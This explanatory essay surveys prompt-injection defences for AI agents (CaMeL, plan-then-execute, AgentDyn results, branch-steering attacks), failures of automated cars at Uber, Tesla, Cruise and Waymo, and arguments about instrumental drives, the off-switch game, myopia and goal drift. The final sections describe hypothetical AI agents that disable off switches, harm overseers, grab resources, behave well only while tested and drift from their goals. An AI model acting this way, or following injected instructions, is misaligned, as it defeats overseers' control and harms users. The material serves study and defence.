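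A plan-then-execute agent first writes down two steps: read today's calendar, then send an email to John's address. It leaves only the body of the email blank. It then carries out only these steps, so the stranger's text cannot add a step or change the recipient. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to building such systems, stresses that the agent must finish the plan before any untrusted data comes in and must not change it afterwards.

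However, plan-then-execute protects the list of actions but not their contents. The model that writes the email still reads the invitation, so the stranger could make it invent a meeting or leave one out. John would then receive a false schedule from an address he trusts.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025, goes further by having the model write its plan as a small computer program. For the schedule task, the program has three lines:

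1. Read today's calendar and store the result as x.
2. Ask a language model to format x as a schedule, and store the answer as x.
3. Email x to John's address.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system divides the work. A privileged model is given the user's request and writes the program, but is never given the calendar's contents. A quarantined model does the formatting in the second line. It reads the stranger's invitation but has no tools, so it can only return text. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. If the injected text misleads the quarantined model, it can change the value of x, but it cannot reach the privileged model, which decides what to do.

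The interpreter also attaches a record to each value, showing where it came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, a short function called a policy checks these records and allows or refuses the call. These checks matter if the user instead asks, "Send today's schedule to my boss, whose address is in the calendar," because the address is now data as well. A stranger who can write to the calendar could supply a false address, and simple plan-then-execute would send the schedule there. In CaMeL, a policy could refuse any recipient whose address came from an untrusted source.

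That policy would refuse the boss's real address too, because it also came from the calendar. So someone has to decide which sources to trust for which purposes. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) observe in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that writing policies takes expertise and that there is no automatic way to derive them. Users also differ in what they are willing to share.

Even so, policies can make distinctions that cruder restrictions can't. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares them with a sandbox, which limits what a program can do. If the sandbox permits email, an attacker may be able to send out private data in a plausible message. CaMeL can permit one email and refuse another, depending on where their contents came from.

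A complete plan can also be checked before any of it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, converts the program into a diagram of all the paths it could take and tests them against rules about the order of events, such as a rule that the agent must get approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. CaMeLoT reports any path that breaks a rule to the planning model, which can repair the program. CaMeL alone would find the problem only when it reached the forbidden step, perhaps after a long and expensive investigation. However, the advance check has to simplify loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

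### What the protection costs

Li and colleagues acknowledge that, on *AgentDojo*, CaMeL reduced the success of attacks to nearly zero while the agent still completed many tasks. But they found that only 6 of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan in response to what it finds, so an agent with a defence could fail all six and still complete 94% of the tasks.

Li and colleagues therefore built *AgentDyn* from 60 tasks that all require replanning. For instance, a purchase might depend on a login request that appears only at the checkout. Their results for GPT-4o show how hard it is to keep an agent both safe and useful. The middle column gives the share of tasks the agent completed when nobody attacked it, and the last column the share of attacks that succeeded.

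| Defence | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 38% |
| Repeat the user's request after each tool call | 63% | 31% |
| Mark untrusted text with special symbols | 55% | 28% |
| Filter out suspected injections (ProtectAI) | 0% | 1% |
| Choose the tools in advance | 8% | 4% |
| Plan in advance, then review changes (DRIFT) | 30% | 1% |
| Run a fixed program (CaMeL) | 0% | 0% |

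CaMeL allowed no attacks, but it also completed no tasks with any of the four models in the comparison, and an agent that did nothing would get the same results. The ProtectAI filter failed because it could not distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones. DRIFT, which lets the agent depart from its initial plan if a second check approves, kept more than half of GPT-4o's ability and stopped nearly all the attacks.

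The test is harsh on CaMeL because every task is of the type it handles worst. Li and colleagues also told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, so that the agents would finish their tasks. In practice, an agent could ask before departing from the plan, although Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions.

Instead of restricting the agent, developers can train the model to follow the user and ignore instructions in data. Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 trained this way, completed 55% of the *AgentDyn* tasks when nobody attacked it, and 9% of attacks succeeded. Li and colleagues consider this balance more practical than that of the other defences. However, the 9% was measured with a fixed attack, and an adaptive attacker might well succeed more often.

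Foerster and colleagues tried to make fixed plans work for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Such agents normally look at the screen after every click, but in this design the planning model never sees it. The planning model writes a program with a branch for each situation it anticipates, such as a cookie notice that may appear. At each branch, a separate vision model identifies which situation has arisen.

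This closely resembles one of Schoppers's universal plans, and size is again a problem. An average plan for these computer tasks had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 tool calls and 4 branches for *AgentDojo*. Roughly half of each plan consisted of alternatives that a given run never used.

Foerster and colleagues report that their system retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models, counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. On the same 109 tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the vision model, the system solved 57% within five attempts but only 28% in one. A user booking a flight through an agent usually can't let it try five times and keep the best attempt. Still, the result shows that agents can complete many tasks that seem to need constant observation by following a plan they wrote without looking.

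The quality of the planner mattered most. On a set of 60 tasks, three very different vision models all scored between 65% and 68% in five attempts. Foerster and colleagues found large differences between nine planning models on a smaller set. Better planners could therefore make this kind of isolation more useful without weakening it.

Fixed programs also take more computing. The version based on CaMeL used about 1.9 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. Another version, based on a system called Fides, used about 30 times as many. It wrote one step at a time while hiding the contents of what the agent had read. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than defences that only filter text or add instructions.

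A planner can't write out the steps in advance if they are in the untrusted data. An agent dealing with a landlord's email must read it to find out whether to pay a bill, arrange a visit or do nothing. Foerster and colleagues regard this as a fundamental limit of strictly separating planning from reading. Ma and colleagues found that attacks were most successful on open requests like these, so a fixed plan is hardest to make for the requests where the agent most needs protection. A fixed plan can also become outdated when the world changes, like any plan that an agent doesn't revise.

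### Why planners can be misled too

CaMeL's fixed plan works against injected instructions, but a fixed plan protects an agent only from what it reads after making the plan. Planning agents can therefore be vulnerable to their surroundings too. Shakey looked before it planned, so a gremlin who moved a block before Shakey took its picture could change the whole plan. A language-model agent that reads ten web pages and reasons about them at length before writing a plan is just as exposed to what those pages contain.

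Some planners have to read outside material before they can plan. *PACE* (2026), another defence for agents that use tools, addresses systems in which the planner sees descriptions written by an attacker. The user's request can also contain hostile text, for example if the user pastes in a passage from an attacker's website. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that plan-then-execute does not protect against this.

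False information can also misdirect a plan while the agent carries it out. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. The attacker cannot add a step, but may be able to deceive the vision model and so influence which existing branch the program takes. In one of their tests, the plan included a reasonable instruction to close the cookie notice. The program followed it exactly, but the agent mistook part of an advertisement for the notice and clicked on it, which took it to a site the attacker had chosen.

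The researchers tried to prevent this by comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and by asking a second model to check the first one's answer. Neither check was reliable, because both relied on evidence from a page the attacker partly controlled. Stricter versions also raised more false alarms about harmless pages.

Some attacks succeed without the agent taking a wrong step. Debenedetti and colleagues describe a case in which a user asks for a hotel recommendation and one hotel's listing contains text that makes the model choose it. The agent searches, compares and recommends, exactly as the user wanted, but its recommendation is worthless, much like that of a person who trusts fake reviews.

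An agent that does hardly any reasoning can be very safe from injected data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a customer-service agent that matches each question to one of a few fixed actions, such as retrieving a link to the customer's last order. The model never sees the results of these actions, so text in them cannot affect what it does next. This agent is less useful than a general assistant. Its safety comes from having few actions and no feedback from untrusted data, rather than from planning.

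Reasoning helps if it leads the agent to check a claim against a source that the person making it does not control. Claudius quoted better prices once it had to look them up before replying to a customer. But in the vote on the chief executive's name, it accepted one employee's account of how his colleagues had voted, although it could have asked them.

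## Late reactions, false alarms and stalled cars on the road

Claudius had plenty of time to check how people had voted, but a car often has very little. At 40 miles per hour, a car that waits one second to find out whether the shape ahead is a person gets about 18 metres closer to it. If the car doesn't wait, it will sometimes brake hard for a shadow while a lorry is close behind it. Automated cars have made both kinds of mistake, and a precaution against one can make the other more likely.

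### When to brake

Suppose the car's software estimates a probability p that there is a hazard ahead. If the car brakes and the road is clear, the false alarm costs C_false. If it carries on and the hazard is real, the miss costs C_miss. Correct decisions cost nothing. Braking then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and carrying on has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Braking is the better choice when

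p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If needless braking has a loss of 10 and failing to brake for an obstacle has a loss of 1,000, a car that minimizes expected loss will brake whenever the probability of an obstacle exceeds 10/1,010, or about 1%. It will sometimes brake when the road is 98% likely to be clear. Passengers will find this annoying, which gives developers a reason to make the car less sensitive.

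The car can also wait for a better look. Suppose one more second would show whether the hazard is real, and let C_late be the harm from braking a second late for a real one. Waiting then has an expected harm of p × C_late, so the car should brake now only if p is above C_false / (C_false + C_late). If the hazard is far away, C_late might be only 20, because the car just has to brake harder. The threshold is then 10/30, or 33%, and the car should usually wait. If the hazard is so close that a second's delay means a collision, C_late rises to 1,000 and the threshold falls back to 1%. On a dry road, full braking from 40 mph takes roughly 18 metres, and the car travels about that far in one second, so waiting a second roughly doubles the distance it needs to stop.

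Like the coffee robot's calculation, these formulas are only as good as the probability that goes into them.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists how the software classified the woman and where it predicted she would go.

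| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown, alternating | Along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
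| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected her from about 107 metres away and kept detecting her, but whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's tracking history and treated it as new. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crossing. It might still have predicted this from her movement if it had steadily classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. As a result, the software had more than four seconds of data on her walking across the road but did not predict that she would continue.

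When the software recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it did not brake, because Uber had programmed a one-second "action suppression" for any situation that called for braking harder than 0.71 g (about 7 metres per second squared) or for a very sudden increase in braking. Uber told the NTSB it was worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the system gave no warning when the second began. When it ended, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. It no longer could, so the system sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

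The car travelled about 19 metres during the suppressed second. A rough calculation from the NTSB's speeds suggests that if the brakes had gone straight to 0.71 g when the emergency began, the impact speed would have been about 17 mph. But the software also limited how fast braking could build up, so the car would still have hit her at over 30 mph. The delay did harm, but the failure to predict her path in the preceding four seconds did more. A lower braking threshold would have made little difference during most of that time, because the software did not predict that she would be in the way.

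Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and there was no mechanism to determine which command the brakes should follow if the systems conflicted. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

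After the crash, Uber made the software keep an object's history when its classification changed, removed the action suppression and left Volvo's braking switched on. It reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it had lowered its maximum testing speed from 45 mph to 25 mph. A slower car has more time to collect sensor data before it must brake, so this doesn't show that the changes wouldn't increase false alarms on faster roads.

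The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she was looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down six seconds before the impact and up again one second before. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start reacting. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, the pedestrian's decision to cross there and weak oversight by Arizona. About five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one, and supervisors rarely looked at the video from inside the cars. Uber's emergency plan depended on one person monitoring the car, although the NTSB points out that people are very bad at monitoring a machine that seldom fails.

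The main fault was an unusual kind of detachment. This car observed its surroundings constantly but discarded what it had learned, unlike the robots that relied on a stale model, which had not observed the world recently enough. The car's protection against over-reaction then used up most of the remaining time.

### Phantom braking in Teslas

Tesla drivers complained that their cars braked for no visible reason, which became known as phantom braking. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in February 2022, after receiving 354 complaints. The investigation covered an estimated 416,000 cars, according to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022). NHTSA closed it on 29 June 2026 without any action by the manufacturer.

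By then the investigation covered 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. The closing document, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), counts about 25,900 incidents, excluding duplicates, and no crashes or injuries. Typically, a car on a fast road lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, with no vehicle ahead of it in the lane. The driver usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. The incidents happened while the car was controlling its own speed, under Tesla's cruise control or one of its more advanced driving systems. NHTSA treats this braking as separate from automatic emergency braking, which comes with visible and audible warnings.

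NHTSA does not explain what the software mistook for an obstacle. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road, and some of Tesla's data was consistent with a link to its switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. An example with invented numbers shows why losing a sensor could matter. Suppose a dark patch in the camera image gives a 5% probability of an obstacle, which is above the 1% threshold. The car also has a radar that detects 90% of real obstacles and wrongly reports one on 10% of empty roads. If the radar detects nothing, the probability drops to about 0.6%, below the threshold, and the car carries on without waiting. With only the camera, the car has to brake, wait, or get better at recognising shadows. The loss of radar is a possible explanation, but NHTSA did not establish it as the cause.

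The danger of braking for a false alarm depends largely on how closely the car behind is following. If a car loses 15 mph over two seconds and the driver behind doesn't react in that time, the gap between them shrinks by about 7 metres. At 65 mph, a driver who keeps two seconds back has a gap of 58 metres and is in little danger, but a driver only 10 metres back loses two-thirds of the gap. If a tailgater raises C_false from 10 to 100, the braking threshold rises from 1% to about 9%. A car with a rear camera could adjust its threshold to the distance of the car behind.

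Tesla released software updates to address the braking in February and March 2022. NHTSA counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The updates may well have helped, but complaints had also risen with publicity, including news of the investigation, so some of the decline may be due to fading attention. NHTSA closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but said it had not ruled out a safety defect.

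Phantom braking is a fairly clear case of over-reaction, and a much less harmful one than Uber's failure to brake. It could still cause indirect harm that wouldn't show up in crash counts. A driver who has overridden ten false alarms may also press the accelerator the eleventh time, when there really is something in the road.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and General Motors. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports show the company in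 the best possible light.

The woman, crossing against the signal, walked across the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the next one, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. While she was in its lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because it predicted, correctly, that she would be out of the lane by the time it reached her path. A human driver in a Nissan then hit her in the next lane. Almost two seconds before the impact, the Cruise car had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but its software did not account for a possible collision between them.

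The impact threw her into the Cruise car's lane, about 6.5 metres in front of the car, which by then was tracking her only intermittently. About half a second later, the car sent a braking command in response to an obstacle it could not identify, and it hit her at 18.6 mph. Cruise called this collision unavoidable. But according to Koopman, Exponent calculated that the car would have missed her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, though a human driver could not have reacted so fast.

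The car came to a stop 1.78 seconds after hitting her and began to move again a twentieth of a second later. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision, the software would either keep the car where it was or pull it over out of traffic, depending on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was, and how severe it seemed. The software misclassified this collision as a side impact, so it made the car pull over. A map error contributed, because the car failed to detect that it was already in the outermost lane.

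The car dragged the woman about six metres at up to 7.7 mph. A wheel then began to spin because her body was resisting the car's motion. The software detected a problem with the car's movement and stopped it. Otherwise, the car might have continued for up to 30 metres. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software detected them briefly, but did not classify or track them.

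The industry calls the aim of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop, which may not be the least risky option. The car had just hit something that it presumed might be a person. The braking rule applies here too, because staying still would at worst have blocked a lane for a few minutes, while moving could seriously injure someone. Even a small probability that she was under the car was a good reason to wait. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving.

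The car's behavior was detached because it carried out a stored response to a different kind of collision from the one that had happened. It responded to feedback about its wheels but not to the images of the person. Like Uber's car, it lost track of someone it had detected seconds earlier. Koopman argues that it should not have "forgotten" a pedestrian who had just been hit a few feet away.

Koopman suggests that the car may have been quick to move because Cruise cars had been publicly criticized for stopping and blocking traffic. He infers this from the circumstances and has no document that proves it. If he is right, an effort to keep cars from blocking traffic helped cause a worse problem. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 driverless cars and updated it so that a car in the same situation would stay put. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once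 in every 10 million to 100 million miles, which is too rare for ordinary road testing to reveal reliably.

The company also handled the aftermath badly. The remote staff had seen and heard the crash, yet Cruise first rated it as minor, and its crisis team did not work out until 3:45 the next morning that the car had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew this before that day's meetings with regulators and city officials. Cruise played, or tried to play, the full video at those meetings but did not mention the dragging. A poor internet connection probably disrupted the video at three of them. Quinn Emanuel did not find that the evidence established intent to deceive. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

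### Waymo in the power cut of December 2025

Waymo's cars caused problems in the same city by standing still. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless taxis, that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

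Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came in at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion.

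During a December power outage in San Francisco, Waymo's robotaxis made nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, according to city officials citing Waymo's data (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Some cars blocked buses and emergency crews. *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (Axios, 2026) quotes a Waymo representative conceding a "small number of instances" in which the company's cars obstructed emergency vehicles. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and in at least one case emergency staff waited 53 minutes for an answer, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

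A queue can grow quickly once requests arrive faster than workers can answer them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 workers each need 30 seconds per check, so they can answer 40 requests a minute. Cars seldom wait long if 35 requests arrive each minute, but at 50 the queue grows by 10 a minute. After an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one would take 15 minutes to reach the front. This pattern fits Waymo's testimony, reported by The Voice of San Francisco, that early in the blackout its cars mostly went through intersections as they would at a four-way stop, but that by evening the growing number of checks had overloaded the system.

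Testing one car at one dark junction would not have revealed the problem, because a single request gets a quick answer. The requests came together because the same power cut caused them all. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, and the gridlock may be hard to clear if the company treats each car as independent instead of deciding which to move first.

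These cars recognised that the signals were dark and had a suitable rule, so neither detachment nor over-reaction describes them well. They stopped because they were waiting for permission, although the result looked like the freezing robot problem, in which robots stop because they can find no safe way forward. The company, rather than the cars, relied on an outdated assumption. Waymo says that it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment, when it had fewer cars, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

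At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary (SFCTA), the company and city officials agreed that first responders too often have to move disabled driverless cars. Waymo's main technical fix is to send its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should shorten the queue, since the information helps explain why a signal is dark. But if it leads to fewer confirmation checks, nobody will be checking for a car's mistakes at some of those junctions.

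## Whether long-range goals make an agent safer or more dangerous

A driverless taxi only has to plan to the end of the trip, but an agent that runs a shop for a year has to plan next month's stock in advance. A weak hold on long-range goals is therefore a defect in a shopkeeping agent like Claudius. It might make a machine powerful enough to resist its owners safer, though, because a machine that gives no weight to what happens next year has less reason to stop them from switching it off.

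### How a harmless goal could make a robot dangerous

According to the case against long-range planners, even a harmless goal can make them dangerous. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, imagines a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. If a roboticist unplugs it, it will win no more games, so it has a reason to prevent that. If it expects the roboticist to keep trying, it has a reason to kill the roboticist, and nothing in its goal counts against doing so. Extra computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so it also has reasons to break into computers and rob banks. It would also resist having checkers added to its goal, because it would then play less chess.

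Omohundro calls these subgoals "drives" because very different goals all lead to them unless something explicitly opposes them. They are instrumental, meaning the robot pursues them only as a means to its real goal. He groups them into self-protection, acquiring resources, using resources efficiently and self-improvement. He allows for rare exceptions, such as a system so poor that it accepts payment for changing its goals. He proposes building machines with cooperative goals and backing this up with laws and enforcement, as societies do with people.

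In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, describes a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. Even if nobody programs it to preserve itself, the robot has a strong incentive to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off. Russell's robot could be dangerous even with perfect information, whereas the coffee robot that drove into a woman did so because its information was out of date.

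Even a short-range goal, such as fetching coffee, can give a robot a reason to resist being switched off. But a short errand limits how much resistance is worthwhile. Disabling the off switch might take a second, while seizing control of the building's power supply would take longer than getting the coffee. The robot also has to understand that it can be switched off, and an agent that would drop an anvil on its own computer lacks that understanding.

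*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, applies the argument to agents that learn by trial and error to maximise a reward. If people can withhold the reward, an agent that plans much further ahead and much better than they do has a strong incentive to remove them from the process, given the opportunity. The paper extends this argument to capable long-term planning agents in general. It proposes that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable ones, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

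They also argue that tests are unlikely to uncover the danger. One plausible reason is that an agent that plans far ahead would gain by behaving well until the test was over. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised its vending-machine benchmark, so an agent could plausibly tell when it is being tested. If a dangerous agent would pass the tests, passing them is weak evidence of safety, and the dispute is very hard to settle by experiment. Sceptics can fairly ask what evidence would show that such an agent was safe enough to build.

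### How much weight the future needs

A simple calculation shows when long-range goals start to make a difference. Let γ (gamma), a number from 0 up to but not including 1, be the weight an agent gives to the next step relative to this one. A reward two steps away then has a weight of γ², a reward three steps away has γ³, and so on. Suppose the agent can pay a cost c now to gain b at every later step. The cost might be the effort of disabling an off switch, and the gain might be the work it can do because nobody interrupts it. The later gains are worth

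bγ + bγ² + bγ³ + … = bγ/(1 − γ)

and paying is worthwhile when this exceeds c, which is the same as saying that γ is greater than c/(b + c).

With b = 1 and c = 5, the agent's behavior changes at γ = 5/6, or about 0.83. At γ = 0.8 the later gains are worth 4, which is less than c, so the agent leaves its off switch alone. At γ = 0.9 the same agent with the same goal disables the switch, because the later gains are worth 9.

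The threshold also depends on how much reward the agent gives up to disable the switch. If it gives up only 0.1, an agent with γ = 0.1 will disable the switch, although it hardly looks past the next step. If it gives up 5 but gains 100 per step, γ only has to exceed about 0.05. A short horizon therefore gives good protection against schemes that require a large sacrifice and pay off slowly, but much less against schemes that require little sacrifice or bring very large gains. Engineers can help by making the switch harder to reach. If the agent had to give up 50 to disable it, with b = 1 again, γ would have to be above 0.98 for the agent to do so.

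The same γ can give very different horizons, depending on how long a step lasts. If γ = 0.99 and a step lasts one second, a reward one minute away keeps 55% of its weight, and a reward ten minutes away keeps 0.2%. If a step lasts a day, a reward two months away keeps 55%.

### Robots that leave the switch alone

Russell's own solution leaves the robot's planning horizon unchanged. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which he co-wrote, describes a robot whose purpose is to benefit a person but which is uncertain about what benefits her. The robot is considering an action that is worth U to her. It can act at once without consulting her, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

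Suppose the robot believes there is a 70% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 30% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If the robot instead waits for a person to decide, and she knows what is good for her, she will allow the action when it is good and block it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. The robot therefore does best to leave its off switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a fully rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad.

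The advantage of waiting can disappear if the robot is certain and the person makes mistakes. If the robot is sure that an action is worth 10 but she wrongly blocks such actions 10% of the time, waiting is worth 9 and acting is worth 10, so it bypasses her. People would sometimes want this. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off switch. If the robot had the doubts in the first example, it would wait unless the person chose wrongly more than 46% of the time.

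*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for people with limited rationality. The robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants, so the paper warns against building AI systems on learned models that don't account for uncertainty. But a robot that keeps learning about people becomes less uncertain, so it has less incentive to leave its switch alone.

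The result also requires the robot to have the right purpose from the start. Omohundro's chess robot would learn nothing relevant to chess from a person reaching for its plug, so it would see the person only as a threat to its power supply. The game contains only one decision, so it shows that planning and deference are compatible in principle but doesn't test whether they would stay compatible over a year of work.

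### Short horizons as a safety property

Some safety researchers have instead suggested making agents myopic. An agent that considers only the current step has no reason to accept a worse result now to gain power it could use later. It also has no reason to behave well in a test so that people will trust it afterwards. If developers could be sure that an agent was myopic, this would largely answer the worry that tests cannot uncover dangerous plans.

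Such an agent would be poor at many jobs. A shopkeeper that cared only about today's bank balance would never order stock, because it would have to pay today for goods that sell next week. A person could supply the missing foresight by rating how promising each action looks, so that the agent only has to seek a high rating now. This resembles Kaelbling and Rosenschein's compiler, which did the reasoning about goals in advance. However, the agent can then plan no better than its rater, and it might learn to make its actions look promising instead of choosing good ones.

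Competition is another problem, because customers will presumably judge agents by their long-term results, as Vending-Bench 2 does. A company that sold only short-sighted agents would lose business to one that didn't, unless a law restricted both. The loss might be small, since most of the futures a planner considers never happen, and an agent could often do better by taking a sensible step and then reassessing. But this is unlikely to be enough for a job such as building a factory, where the early steps bring only costs.

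Short-sightedness also causes harm. A myopic agent running a pump will skip an oil change that costs 1 today and would prevent damage of 50 next month. It will also ignore pollution that takes a year to appear. And it can still delete a company's database in a single step, because a short horizon limits what the agent gains from later events but doesn't limit the damage it can do now.

It is also hard to verify that an agent is myopic. A language model may carry out long plans even though developers train it partly by having it predict just the next word. Its training text includes people carrying out such plans, and a model that continues the text well may continue the plans too.

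### A robot with no goal to defend

An agent can also look purposeful but have no goal at all. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, an essay by the blogger Yvain, describes a robot that rolls forward, sweeps a camera across the scene and fires a laser at anything sufficiently blue. It has no goal of ridding the world of blue objects, though an onlooker would conclude that it does. If a grey projector shows it a hologram of a blue object, the robot fires through the hologram every time and leaves the projector alone. If someone fits it with a lens that makes yellow things look blue, it shoots at yellow things.

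The robot does nothing to stop the person with the lens unless that person is wearing blue. Omohundro's chess robot would resist a change to its goal, but this robot, which Yvain calls a "behavior-executor", only follows a rule, and the rule doesn't cover lenses. Adding a module with human-level intelligence would not help if the module had no control over the laser. The module would understand holograms, but the robot would keep shooting at them.

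Commenters on the essay asked what would change if the robot did plan. One proposed a version that models the world as a grid of coloured cells, predicts the effect of each shot and prefers outcomes with fewer blue cells. In ordinary rooms it would behave exactly like the original. Another suggested that a robot whose goal was to avoid seeing blue might find a mirror and burn out its own camera. Watching two machines in ordinary conditions may therefore not reveal which has a goal, and the difference may appear only when somebody interferes.

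Having no goal made the robot easy to modify but not safe. It was a danger to anyone in a blue coat and, after its lens was changed, to anyone in a yellow one.

### Agents that drift from their goals

Language-model agents receive a goal in words and often pursue it sensibly, but they can also depart from it over time, which researchers call goal drift. Goal drift is different from changing a plan, because an agent can revise its plan many times while pursuing the same goal.

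Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured drift by having four models manage a simulated share portfolio. Each agent had standing instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It then received news stories and emails that favoured the other goal. Unlike the injected text in a hijacking attack, these messages contained no instruction to change goals. Arike and colleagues ran each test 20 times and compared the share of its budget that the agent invested in line with its goal, with and without this pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gave a drift score of 0.2.

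When the instructions only stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted most from the profit goal, with scores above 0.9. Telling agents to pursue their "one and only" goal nearly eliminated the drift. The messages most effective at causing drift appealed to the agent's training to be helpful, harmless and honest, for example by explaining how a change of direction would help pension funds.

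In a harder test, agents had to pursue one goal temporarily for the sake of another, such as making money until the fund reached a certain size and then switching to cutting emissions. Arike and colleagues were looking for early signs that an agent would come to treat a means as a permanent end. All four models drifted more after longer temporary phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 trading quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right shares after 64. Agents failed to sell the old shares more often than they bought new ones of the wrong kind. So drift doesn't necessarily make an agent less like Omohundro's chess robot. An agent that keeps making money after it should have stopped has drifted into one of the drives Omohundro described, though without any plan to protect itself.

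To find what caused the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with a single repeated token of the same total length. Drift was mostly much lower, so distance from the original instruction explains little. When they instead replaced the agent's own past messages with random strings, drift increased with the number of such messages. This suggests that agents copy patterns from their own history, though most of the correlations were not statistically significant. In the simpler test, the same habit could make an agent look steadfast, because it could stay on course just by repeating its earlier trades.

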